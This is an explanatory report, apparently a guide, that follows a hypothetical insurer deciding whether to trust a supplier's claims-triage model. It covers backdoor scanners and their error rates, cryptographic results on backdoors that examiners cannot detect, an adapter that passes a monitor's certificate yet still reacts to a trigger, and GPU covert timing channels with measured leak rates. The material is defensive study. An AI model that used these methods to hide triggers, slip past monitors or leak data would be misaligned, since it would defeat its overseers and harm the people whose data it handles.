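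The insurer could make this comparison in minutes, but its backdoor would be harder to spot. An unexpected web address stands out on a page of words, whereas "pay without review" is a label the supplier was supposed to teach the model. The insurer should also treat the figures with caution because nearly all of them come from one model with 270 million weights. In a small trial on a model with a billion weights, the method flagged all nine backdoored versions and none of the 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

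### What a positive or negative result means

A detector that catches 91.4% of backdoored models can still be wrong about most of the models it flags if backdoors are rare. Nobody knows how common they are, so suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and that someone runs Zeng and colleagues' detector on a million models.

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 914 | 96,677 | 97,591 |
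| Not flagged | 86 | 902,323 | 902,409 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 914 of the 97,591 flagged models (0.94%) have a backdoor, so an insurer that rejected every flagged model would reject more than 100 clean ones for each backdoored one. Not being flagged is more informative, because it lowers the probability that a model has a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500.

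Using odds makes it easy to repeat the same calculation with other starting probabilities. A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 91.4/9.7, or about 9.4, and a clean result multiplies them by 8.6/90.3, or about 0.095. If the model had passed through several unknown intermediaries, the insurer might start from a probability of one in 20. A flag would then raise it to about 33%, and a clean result would lower it to about one in 200.

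The scanners described above give quite different answers for a starting point of one in 1,000.

| Scanner and backdoor | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Probability after a flag | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, small weight edits | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 0.9% | 1 in 10,500 |
| Bulut, changed web address | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 3.7% | 1 in 6,600 |
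| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 8% if the false-positive rate is 1%, 0.4% if it is 20% | 1 in 8,100 or 1 in 6,600 |

The meaning of a flag depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate, and the false-positive rate is also less certain. Three false alarms in 31 clean models are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 26%. Scanner developers could easily reduce this uncertainty by testing several hundred more clean models, as Bulut did.

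Running many scanners does not solve the problem by itself, because false alarms add up. If five independent scanners each flagged 10% of clean models, 41% of clean models would fail at least one scan. The insurer should decide in advance how it will respond when a scanner flags a model.

The insurer's best response to a flag is to test it directly. Microsoft's scanner returns a candidate trigger, which the insurer can insert into 100 claims that need an adjuster. If the labels change to "pay without review" when the phrase is present and change back when the insurer removes it, the insurer has demonstrated the backdoor and no longer needs the base rate. According to Kaur, if a procedure produces a harmful output that testers can reproduce, and would do so by mistake in only one clean model in 1,000, a single such finding multiplies the odds by 1,000. That would raise the insurer's odds from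 one in 1,000 to about even. An activation ranking or an agent's audit can also suggest which claims to test in this way.

The insurer can't follow up a clean result in this way, and each probability above applies only to the kind of backdoor tested. Zeng and colleagues' figure of one in 10,500, for example, applies to their own type of weight edit. For a type that a scanner never detects, such as Bulut's one-character changes, a clean result barely changes the odds. Better scanners will cover more types, although theorems show that some backdoors can escape every efficient test. The insurer can record which kinds of backdoor it has looked for, with which scanner and on which version of the model, and scan again when better scanners appear.

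## What no inspection of the model can establish

Could better scanners eventually rule out every kind of backdoor? Discussions of this question often run together three claims.

- **Hidden behaviour is hard to find today.** Tests support this, since even good scanners miss some of the backdoors that researchers plant.
- **In some models, finding it would take an unrealistic amount of computing.** Cryptographers have proved this for certain kinds of model, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.
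- **Nobody can find it in any model.** No one has shown this, and as a general statement it is false, because scanners do find many planted backdoors.

The proofs behind the second claim also depend on how much access the examiner has to the model. They show that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any model from an examiner who can only send queries, but they cover only a few special kinds of model when the examiner has the weights.

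### The 2022 theorems

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company secretly wants to sell customers a way to get any loan approved.

1. There is an honest training procedure, which produces a normal model.
2. The attacker controls the training and uses a different procedure, which produces a model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can make a small change to any input that reverses the model's answer.
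3. The examiner has limited time. Their test must be efficient, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.
4. Some mathematical problem is so hard that no efficient method solves it.

No efficient test can therefore tell the backdoored model from an honest one. For any such test, the probability that it flags the backdoored model differs only negligibly from the probability that it flags the honest one. The difference shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every fixed c as the problem size n grows.

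This backdoor is more flexible than the repair-garage rule. A dishonest supplier could tell each claimant to change a few digits of the amount and the spelling of an address, with different changes for every claim, so the insurer would have no single name to look for.

If an examiner can only send queries, an attacker can hide a backdoor by building a digital signature check into the model. The model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check sets the answer; otherwise, the ordinary classifier does. Only the holder of the private key can make a valid signature, so the examiner cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

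This works for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, the input must have room for a signature. A free-text description of an accident has plenty, but a claim form with ten fields and twenty options in each holds only about 43 bits, and a common type of signature takes 512.

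An examiner with the weights still couldn't forge a signature but might notice the code that checks for one. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that the logic of this check is plainly present in the weights. Further training might not remove the check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training steps no longer change it.

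### When the examiner has the weights

Hiding a backdoor from someone who holds the weights is harder, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved it possible only for two simple kinds of network. In one, the developer draws the first layer of weights at random, leaves it fixed and trains only the output layer. The model computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ),

where the gᵢ and bᵢ are random and the wᵢ come from training. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine, and with it the model's answer.

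Telling the two distributions apart would be as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers trust these problems enough to base new quantum-resistant standards on them. The attacker needs to tamper only with the random numbers, so they can use exactly the data and training program that the client specified.

The other kind of network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The attacker makes its random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction. Detecting this is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), a statistical problem researchers believe is hard. The guarantee is somewhat weaker here because, as Eggen and colleagues note, the examiner's advantage over guessing shrinks too slowly to count as negligible in cryptography.

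Both backdoors use the same key for every input, so anyone who compares one altered input with its original can work out the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more serious weakness in the lattice version. Someone without the key can efficiently find alterations at least as effective as those the key provides, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no advantage over anyone else.

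Their own construction covers deeper networks, and even an examiner with unlimited computing power cannot reliably detect the backdoor. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a range. Under these conditions, honest and backdoored weights follow almost the same probability distribution. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the gap between the distributions is roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

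In this case, the key instead lets the attacker change an input substantially while barely changing the model's output. An examiner with unlimited time could find such pairs of inputs by brute force, but honestly trained models have them too.

### What carries over to language models

The insurer's triage model fits none of these descriptions, because its developer trained every layer. Several later results come closer to it.

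*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of rewriting programs to conceal how they work. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the method is far from practical, and in the paper's construction even models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits. An insurer that found such a circuit in a triage model could refuse the model for that reason alone.

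In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Even with the weights, an examiner cannot efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor. Eggen and colleagues note that this falls short of full undetectability, so an examiner might still notice that something is there. *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (2026) shows how much depth and width is enough for a transformer to compute standard cryptographic functions.

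Two results from May 2026 concern backdoors in modern image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, proves that finding their backdoor is as hard as sparse PCA. But the clean model in the proof is a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights, so an examiner who had the published original could see that someone had changed the weights, though perhaps not why. Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two widely used designs, and none of the five defences they tried removed the backdoors without ruining the model. They conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable but have not proved it.

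| Result | What the examiner has | Kind of model | What undetectability rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, signature check | Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, cosine network | Weights and training data | One layer of fixed random features | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, ReLU network | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
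| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | No unproved assumption |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Networks and language models with obfuscated circuits | Secure obfuscation exists |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Image classifiers with added noise | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | Weights | Modern image classifiers | A conjecture |

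None of these results proves that a language model trained in the usual way can contain a backdoor that no efficient examiner with access to its weights could find. But none rules this out, so the lack of proof should give the insurer little reassurance.

### Learning the trigger rule from examples

Some replies to the theorems concern how the backdoor got into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter only through the labels of training examples, as when someone slips false claims into the supplier's data. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could therefore learn the same rule by running the same training, and if the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too.

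Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using rules about lists of 16 numbers. An easy rule depended on the number in one secret position, and a hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16. With 10,000 trigger examples, the models learned the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For the hard rule, neither the models nor the defender did better than guessing.

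The argument assumes that the defender has a supply of labelled triggers, which the insurer lacks. Kaneko tried to find triggers using an existing search method that was given the harmful output. The method worked well for triggers of one or two strings but needed more examples for three to eight. Most runs failed when ten strings had to appear together.

Who planted the backdoor matters to the insurer. If an outsider poisoned an honest supplier's data with false labels, cryptography does not stop a defender who has enough triggers from learning the rule. A dishonest supplier can avoid this by editing the weights or tampering with the random numbers.

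### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues ask in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) whether a defender could remove a backdoor without detecting it. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that 99 + 1 gives 0, but it gives wrong answers for a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 38, and asks for 7 + 38, which is 45, then 5 − 38, which is 67, and then 45 + 67, which is 12. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely, even if the user never learns where the errors are.

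A similar method works for models where the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input in question, queries the model on both, and extends the line through their answers to estimate the answer for the original input. The attacker cannot have corrupted the model's answers to most random inputs without spoiling its general accuracy, so repeating the process and taking the median estimate limits the backdoor's influence. This works even if the backdoor is undetectable and the defender can only query the model.

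The method depends on the form of the correct answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give versions for functions that are close to linear, close to polynomial, or dominated by a few simple patterns. In the basic linear version, errors can grow in proportion to the number of input values. For insurance claims written as text, there is no known formula of this kind for the correct labels, and no obvious way to choose two random claims whose labels determine the label of a third.

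Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested averaging the model's answers over slightly altered inputs. This can cancel the effect of small changes made with the key, but an attacker who knows how much the defender alters the inputs can prepare larger changes.

### Why source code would not settle the matter

Even if the supplier handed over its training program and data, the insurer could still be uncertain about the model. Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why complete source code is not enough even for ordinary software.

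A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with an older version of itself. Thompson described an attack that exploits this:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
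3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it and restores the original source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler now looks clean, yet every new compiler still inserts the password. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves. He added that an attacker could use other programs that handle code, or even the hardware's built-in instructions, in the same way.

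Training turns data and code into a model roughly as a compiler turns source code into a program. An insurer that read every line of the triage supplier's code and every insurance claim used in training would still rely on the base model, the software libraries and the machines. The cosine network closely parallels Thompson's compiler, because its random number generator can be compromised even when its data and training program are clean.

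Ordinary compilers have a partial remedy. David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler. The tester then uses the result to compile the same source code again and checks that the output matches the suspect compiler exactly. This works because compilation can be made repeatable. Model training seldom is, so a mismatch between a retrained model and the original would prove little.

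### Auditing without the weights

An auditor who can only send queries is in an even weaker position than one who holds the weights. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that such an auditor cannot study a system's parts separately and gets little help in tracing a failure to its cause. The signature theorem strengthens their case because it shows that a supplier could give any classifier a backdoor that no feasible number of queries would reveal. Casper and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to the weights, but the theorems for examiners who have that access show that it does not guarantee finding a backdoor either.

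Suppliers often refuse to share weights because the weights are valuable trade secrets. Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors work with the weights securely. Cryptographers have since worked on another approach using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a supplier convince an auditor that a claim about the weights is true without revealing them. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the supplier to a specific set of weights without disclosing them. The usefulness of such a proof to a buyer depends on the exact claim it proves.

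### Proofs of training and of test results

A proof of training shows that the committed model came from running a declared training algorithm on a committed dataset. It could stop a supplier from secretly adding data or editing the weights afterwards. But, like the supplier's signature, it would be just as valid for a model trained on planted claims. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, the supplier could prove it drew them properly, or several parties could generate them together.

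The other obstacle is computing time. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take more than ten days, and language models are much larger and train for longer. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step at that scale with current techniques.

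zkLLMPoT proves a model's score on a test, not how the model was trained, although its name is short for "zero-knowledge proof of training". The supplier commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs, so the supplier cannot adjust the model to the test. The supplier then runs the model on those inputs and proves the resulting score. Liang and colleagues measured proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations their prototype covered.

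The proof shows that v = L(f(S)), where f is the committed model, S is the auditor's set of test inputs, L is the scoring rule and v is the score. The insurer would then have an accuracy figure it could trust for a model whose weights it cannot see. But like any accuracy test, this one would miss the garage rule unless a test claim named the garage.

### Proofs that a model produced an output

A customer of a hosted model may also want to know whether the provider is running the model it advertises. *NanoZK* (2026) identifies the risks that the provider substitutes a cheaper model or returns an answer that did not come from the claimed computation. A proof of inference addresses both by showing that the committed weights, used in the declared architecture, produce a given output from a given input.

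*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that one system produces such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving all 10,000 of the insurer's daily claims would require about 104 such systems running around the clock. The provider could instead answer immediately and prove only the answers the insurer later selects for audit.

A proof of inference shows only that the committed weights produced the output. If those weights contain the garage rule, the false label it produces, "pay without review", will still have a valid proof. The insurer therefore needs separate evidence that the committed model is the one somebody tested.

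The proof does not even establish that the provider did as much computing as the model's size implies. Gong and colleagues show that a provider can fill most of a large architecture with weights that have no real effect and compute the answers with a much smaller model inside it. The proofs remain valid because the equations still hold.

Like the signature types in common use, *NanoZK*'s proofs would not withstand a sufficiently powerful quantum computer.

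### ServeGuard's bounded certificate

In *ServeGuard*, Dahlem and Vieira (2026) prove a narrower result, that an adapter could react to a signal that a safety monitor does not detect. The monitor they study watches a model's internal activity but responds only to certain patterns in it. GPT-2, a small older language model, passes a list of 768 numbers from layer to layer for each token. The monitor does not detect changes in 640 of the 768 independent directions, so the adapter's signal could lie in those.

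Checking whether an adapter uses the blind directions does not identify harmful adapters, because harmless ones use them too. An ordinary trained adapter had 88% of its strength in those directions, and a random one had 91%. Dahlem and Vieira therefore have the supplier build the adapter so that it cannot read the blind directions.

An adapter's effect is the product of two matrices, BA, where A determines what the adapter reads and B what it writes. Let M be the matrix that describes what the monitor reads. The supplier constructs A so that A = CM for some matrix C. If δ is a change that the monitor cannot register, then Mδ = 0, and so

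BAδ = BCMδ = 0.

The adapter does not react to the change. The supplier commits to A and C and proves that A = CM without revealing either. The insurer calculates the monitor M from the public base model, so the supplier cannot substitute a more convenient one. A further check at loading time compares the adapter with the one the supplier committed to, but this requires the insurer to hold the adapter's weights.

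For all twelve layers of GPT-2, making the proofs took 555 seconds and checking them took 4.1 seconds. The restriction also did little harm to useful training. On a model with half a billion weights, adapters limited to a quarter of the directions kept 98% to 99% of the benefit of unrestricted ones.

The certificate therefore proves that the adapter adds no response to signals in directions the declared monitor cannot detect. It covers only the "value" part of the attention mechanism, which determines what information a layer picks up from each token, and does not cover backdoors in the base model. Dahlem and Vieira list the behaviour of the finished model as "not certified".

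They also built an adapter that passes every check and still reacts to a trigger. Its effect on the model's output was seven times as strong for the trigger prompt as for other prompts, because it read the trigger through directions that the monitor covers. The garage's name could be such a trigger. The certificate is therefore most useful to an insurer that runs the declared monitor, and even then someone has to recognise that a signal in the monitor's readings is harmful.

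## Partitioning a shared system

Since no inspection can rule out every backdoor, the insurer also has to limit what a bad model could do to payroll and the customer database. It can run the model in a partition, a part of the cluster whose contents can affect the rest only through permitted channels. For the triage model, these channels would carry claims in and labels out. People use "isolated" to describe both a separate user account and a separate machine, so the insurer needs a definition precise enough to check a design against.

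### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by passing the data to its owner. Bad work leaves evidence in the form of wrong outputs, but a leak usually leaves none. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he listed ways a program could leak:

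- It remembers the data and returns them when its owner calls it later.
- It writes them to a permanent or temporary file that its owner can read.
- It sends a message to another program that its owner controls.
- It encodes them in the bill, for example in the amount of computing it charges for.
- It opens and closes a file in a pattern that another program can detect, because the system won't let both use the file at once.
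- It varies how hard it works the machine, and another program measures the slowdown.

The last two are covert channels, which pass information through something not meant for communication.

Lampson's simplest remedy was to forbid the confined program from calling any other program, but this is impractical because even reading a file means calling the operating system. He therefore required that everything the program calls be either confined as well or trusted not to leak. The trusted part belongs to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. The insurer has less to check when this base is smaller.

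### A shared machine that looks like separate ones

In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) proposed designing a secure system as if each component had its own computer, connected to the others only by known communication lines. A small program, the separation kernel, then recreates this arrangement on one machine. It succeeds if, for every component, the shared machine is indistinguishable from the separate ones.

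Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. One component handles readable text and another connects to the network. Message contents may pass between them only through the encryption unit. Addresses have to stay readable, so they take a bypass, where a simple "censor" checks that nothing else passes through. The component that handles readable text can be large and untrustworthy, because its data can reach the network only through the encryption unit or the censor.

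The insurer can draw its own system in the same way, with payroll, the customer database and the triage model on three imaginary machines. Payroll has no line to the model. The database connects to the model through a small gateway program that sends out claims and accepts labels. Rushby and Randell (1983) distinguish separation, which keeps components apart, from mediation, which controls what passes between them, and recommend a different mechanism for each. Checking labels at the gateway doesn't protect the database if the model can reach it some other way.

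One early separation kernel, which ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer, occupied only about 5,000 words of memory. It gave each component a fixed area of memory. It also banned direct memory access, in which a device reads or writes memory without going through the processor, because such access bypassed the machine's memory protection. A modern cluster can't adopt that ban because graphics processors depend on direct memory access.

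### Noninterference as a formula

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, turned the idea of isolation into a condition that can be checked. Let w be a sequence of commands from all the users of a system, and let see(w, u) be what user u sees after the system has carried them out. Let purge(w, G) be the same sequence without the commands from a group of users G. The group G does not interfere with u if

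see(w, u) = see(purge(w, G), u)

for every possible sequence w. In other words, u's observations would be the same if G had done nothing.

Consider a toy system with two users, Payroll and Triage, and a disk with four empty blocks. The only command, "save", fills one block and replies "saved", or replies "full" if no block is empty. Each user sees only the replies to their own commands. Suppose Payroll saves four times and then Triage saves once.

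| Version of the disk | What Triage sees | What Triage sees without Payroll's commands |
|---|---|---|
| Both users share four blocks | "full" | "saved" |
| Each user has two blocks | "saved" | "saved" |
| Each has two blocks, and Triage can time the reply | "saved" after 5 ms | "saved" after 1 ms |

With shared blocks, Payroll interferes with Triage even though Triage cannot read any of Payroll's data. If there were also a "delete" command, Payroll could send a message one bit at a time by filling and emptying the disk.

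With fixed shares, Triage's first two saves succeed and all later ones fail, whatever Payroll does. The condition therefore holds for every sequence, not just the one in the table. But Triage can't use Payroll's blocks even when they are empty.

The last row assumes that the disk handles commands in order and takes 1 ms for each. The disk works as before, but Triage now has a clock, so the condition fails again. A claim of noninterference therefore depends on listing everything a user can observe.

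The condition also covers influence in only one direction. If Payroll does not interfere with Triage, no salary information reaches the model. To ensure that the model can't corrupt or delay payroll, the insurer has to check that Triage does not interfere with Payroll.

Permitted channels complicate the formula because the model is supposed to affect the claims system by sending it labels. Rushby (1992) explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to allow for this was incorrect. Haigh and Young's later definition depends on what happens after each action. In the insurer's case, the model's action may affect the claims system only if the gateway acts in between. The definition does not cover whether the gateway lets through a harmful label, so the gateway needs separate limits on what it passes.

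### Separation in space and in time

The PDP-11 kernel let each component keep the processor until the component released it. That was acceptable for a single-purpose device, but on a shared cluster a model stuck in a loop could stop payroll from running.

Aircraft designers faced this problem when they began to run several flight functions on one computer. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, distinguishes spatial from temporal partitioning. Spatial partitioning means that software in one partition cannot change another partition's software or private data, or control its devices. The Soviet Union lost its Phobos 1 spacecraft through a fault of this kind, when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a flight-control function. Temporal partitioning means that software in one partition cannot affect the service another partition gets from shared resources, including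 how fast the resources respond and how regularly they are available.

Hardware usually enforces the spatial part. Whenever a program uses a memory address, a memory management unit checks it against a table that only the kernel can change. For the temporal part, the kernel can follow a fixed timetable. Rushby gives the example of a partition that receives 20 ms in every 100 ms. A small schedule might look like this:

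| Time in each 100 ms cycle | Partition |
|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | Autopilot |
| 20–50 ms | Cockpit displays |
| 50–70 ms | Autopilot |
| 70–80 ms | Self-test |
| 80–100 ms | Reserve |

If the self-test gets stuck in a loop, a timer returns control to the kernel at 80 ms and the autopilot starts on time in the next cycle. If the displays finish at 35 ms, the processor sits idle until 50 ms, because starting the autopilot early would make its timing depend on the displays. If a display button interrupts the processor during the autopilot's turn, even recording the event also takes time from the autopilot, so the kernel should hold the signal until the displays' next turn.

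Aircraft designers mainly want to stop faults from spreading, so they may let a partition start with another's leftover values in the processor's registers, provided it never relies on them. In a secure system, however, the kernel has to erase those values because they could be confidential data, such as salaries. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, quotes ARINC 653, the avionics standard for partitioned software, as warning that compliance does not assure robust partitioning.

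### Why shared hardware rarely meets the condition

Operators share hardware so that one program can use capacity another leaves idle. But if the triage model runs faster whenever payroll is idle, its speed depends on payroll, which violates noninterference. Processors share memory controllers, connections between chips, and caches, which hold recently used data, and each of these can be slower when another program is using it.

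Lampson noted that a program can encode its message to get through reliably despite noise, as long as its effect on the system is not zero. According to Purdue University's lecture slides on a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, closing timing channels would require giving each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, but users would still have clocks outside the system. Lipner concluded that closing these channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

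For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested an easier goal: limiting how many bits per second a covert channel can carry. Whether the limit is low enough depends on the secret. At 20 bits per second, a program would need almost 13 years to send a million customer records of 1,000 bytes each, but about 13 seconds to send a 256-bit encryption key. An insurer that can't close every covert channel can still deny the model access to encryption keys.

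### From processes to separate machines

Tenants are the programs or customers that share a machine. The common software boundaries between them differ in how much code the tenants share, but all of these boundaries rely on the processor and its built-in software.

| Boundary | How it separates tenants | What they still share | What the insurer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The operating system gives each program its own memory | Operating-system kernel, usually files and network, hardware | The whole kernel and every program with administrator rights |
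| Container | Each tenant also gets its own view of files, programs and network, with limits on its use of the machine | Kernel and hardware | The whole kernel and the container software |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, handles most requests | The main kernel, through a narrower interface, and hardware | The second kernel and the parts of the main kernel it uses |
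| Small virtual machine | Each tenant runs its own kernel on simulated hardware with few devices | Hypervisor, processor and memory system | The hypervisor, the host system and a small device simulator |
| Full virtual machine | The same, with many more simulated devices | Hypervisor, processor and memory system | The hypervisor, the host system and a larger device simulator |
| Dedicated machine | Each tenant has its own hardware | Network, central storage and management tools | Those shared services and the machine's firmware |

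A hypervisor is the program that runs virtual machines. The biggest step in the table comes where tenants stop sharing a full operating-system kernel. Rushby made the same comparison in 1999, noting that partitions built on an ordinary operating system rely on much of its software, while partitions built on a minimal kernel rely only on that kernel and the hardware. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code. Any one machine uses only part of it, but a flaw in that part can let a program escape its container.

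The order of the two kinds of virtual machine is debatable. A full virtual machine simulates more devices, so it has more code that could contain a flaw. But it is more practical for AI because it can usually control a whole graphics processor, which some small virtual machines don't support.

A graphics processor can also weaken the boundaries higher up the table. Containers on one machine share a graphics driver, a large program with extensive rights over the machine. gVisor also has to pass many graphics requests to that driver. *GPUBreach*, from heise online, reports that security researchers have shown that disturbances in graphics memory, combined with driver flaws, can let an attacker take over a whole system. If the insurer assigns a whole graphics processor to a virtual machine, the driver runs inside the partition, so a flaw in it need not expose the host.

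None of the software boundaries removes timing channels. A virtual machine stops the model from reading the payroll system's files, but the model and the payroll system can still compete for the same memory controller, and the resulting delays can leak information between them.

### Sharing a graphics processor

A graphics processor (GPU) does most of a language model's calculations. GPUs are expensive, and a single small model seldom keeps one busy, so operators have good reason to share them.

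**Time-slicing** is the default on NVIDIA's GPUs. Programs take turns using the whole GPU. This resembles the avionics schedule, except that a turn can end early when a program has little to do. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to spy on a neighbouring program. The spying program ran an empty loop slightly longer than one turn, so the time it took included the neighbour's turn. These times were used to identify which of 20 network designs the neighbour was training. The average F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, was 94.4%, but it fell as low as 50.2% when the number of other programs on the GPU varied. Fixed turns should remove this signal but would leave the GPU idle more often.

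NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs several programs at once instead. According to *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025), the service can divide the computing units but leaves caches and memory control shared. It suits programs that are trusted not to harm one another.

**Hardware partitions** separate workloads more fully. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides some data-centre GPUs into up to seven parts, each with its own computing units, section of the large cache, memory controllers and memory. The parts still share the connection to the host computer and, according to the same scheduling paper, a cache of address translations.

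According to NVIDIA's documentation, MIG protects against attacks through the cache. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Bars*, tested this on an H100 GPU and confirmed that one partition could not push another's data out of the cache. However, whenever a program started a new calculation, the GPU issued a memory barrier, a command that keeps memory operations in order. The barrier slowed one type of read in every partition. By timing these reads, an attacker could tell which language model another partition was running and estimate the length of the model's inputs and outputs.

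*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports a faster channel on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU. The chip counts how often the GPU uses each area of the processor's memory and moves busy areas to the GPU, by default after 256 uses. All MIG partitions share a limited number of counters. A sender can use so many areas that the chip reassigns the receiver's counter, and the receiver detects this because its data don't move when expected. The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors.

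A related leak on the GH200 matters more for payroll, which runs on ordinary processors, because it also affects tenants that do not use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues could infer what such a tenant was running because some of its memory operations delayed the driver. NVIDIA replied that it does not consider the findings a security issue, since the leakage is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share its NVLink connection. The researchers answer that their attack does not require a shared connection.

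Virtual GPUs, which cloud providers offer for virtual machines, have a similar weakness. Jin, Guo and Zhang demonstrated two attacks between virtual machines through the GPU's address-translation caches.

**Whole-device assignment** gives each tenant a separate GPU, but the GPUs may still share a path to the rest of the machine. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) sent over 70,000 bits per second between two GPUs joined by NVLink, with a 4.8% error rate. They also found leakage between virtual machines on Google's cloud.

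*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a timing leak that needs no link between the GPUs. Modern machines let GPUs access main memory directly but check each address against a table stored there. When one GPU used many different areas of memory, the extra table look-ups slowed the other GPU's reads. The signal disappeared when the checking was switched off. The check that keeps the GPUs' memory separate therefore also leaks information about one GPU's memory use through the timing of the other's reads.

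They used this signal to rank a neighbouring model's answers by length almost perfectly (correlation 0.99). They could also often tell when a model had refused a request, if its refusals were shorter than its answers. But the attack worked only on models that kept sending data to main memory, and it failed on about a third of new runs. One widely used serving setup, which sent its data in short bursts, did not leak measurably. Placing the tenants on different memory controllers reduced the delay from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one nanosecond.

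The three measured speeds of deliberate transmission give a sense of scale. The times below ignore errors and the extra data needed to correct them.

| Channel | Bits per second | One 256-bit key | A million 1,000-byte records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, separate GPUs through main memory | 20 | 13 seconds | 12.7 years |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues, MIG partitions on a GH200 | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 11 days |
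| Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, separate GPUs through NVLink | 70,000 | 0.004 seconds | 32 hours |

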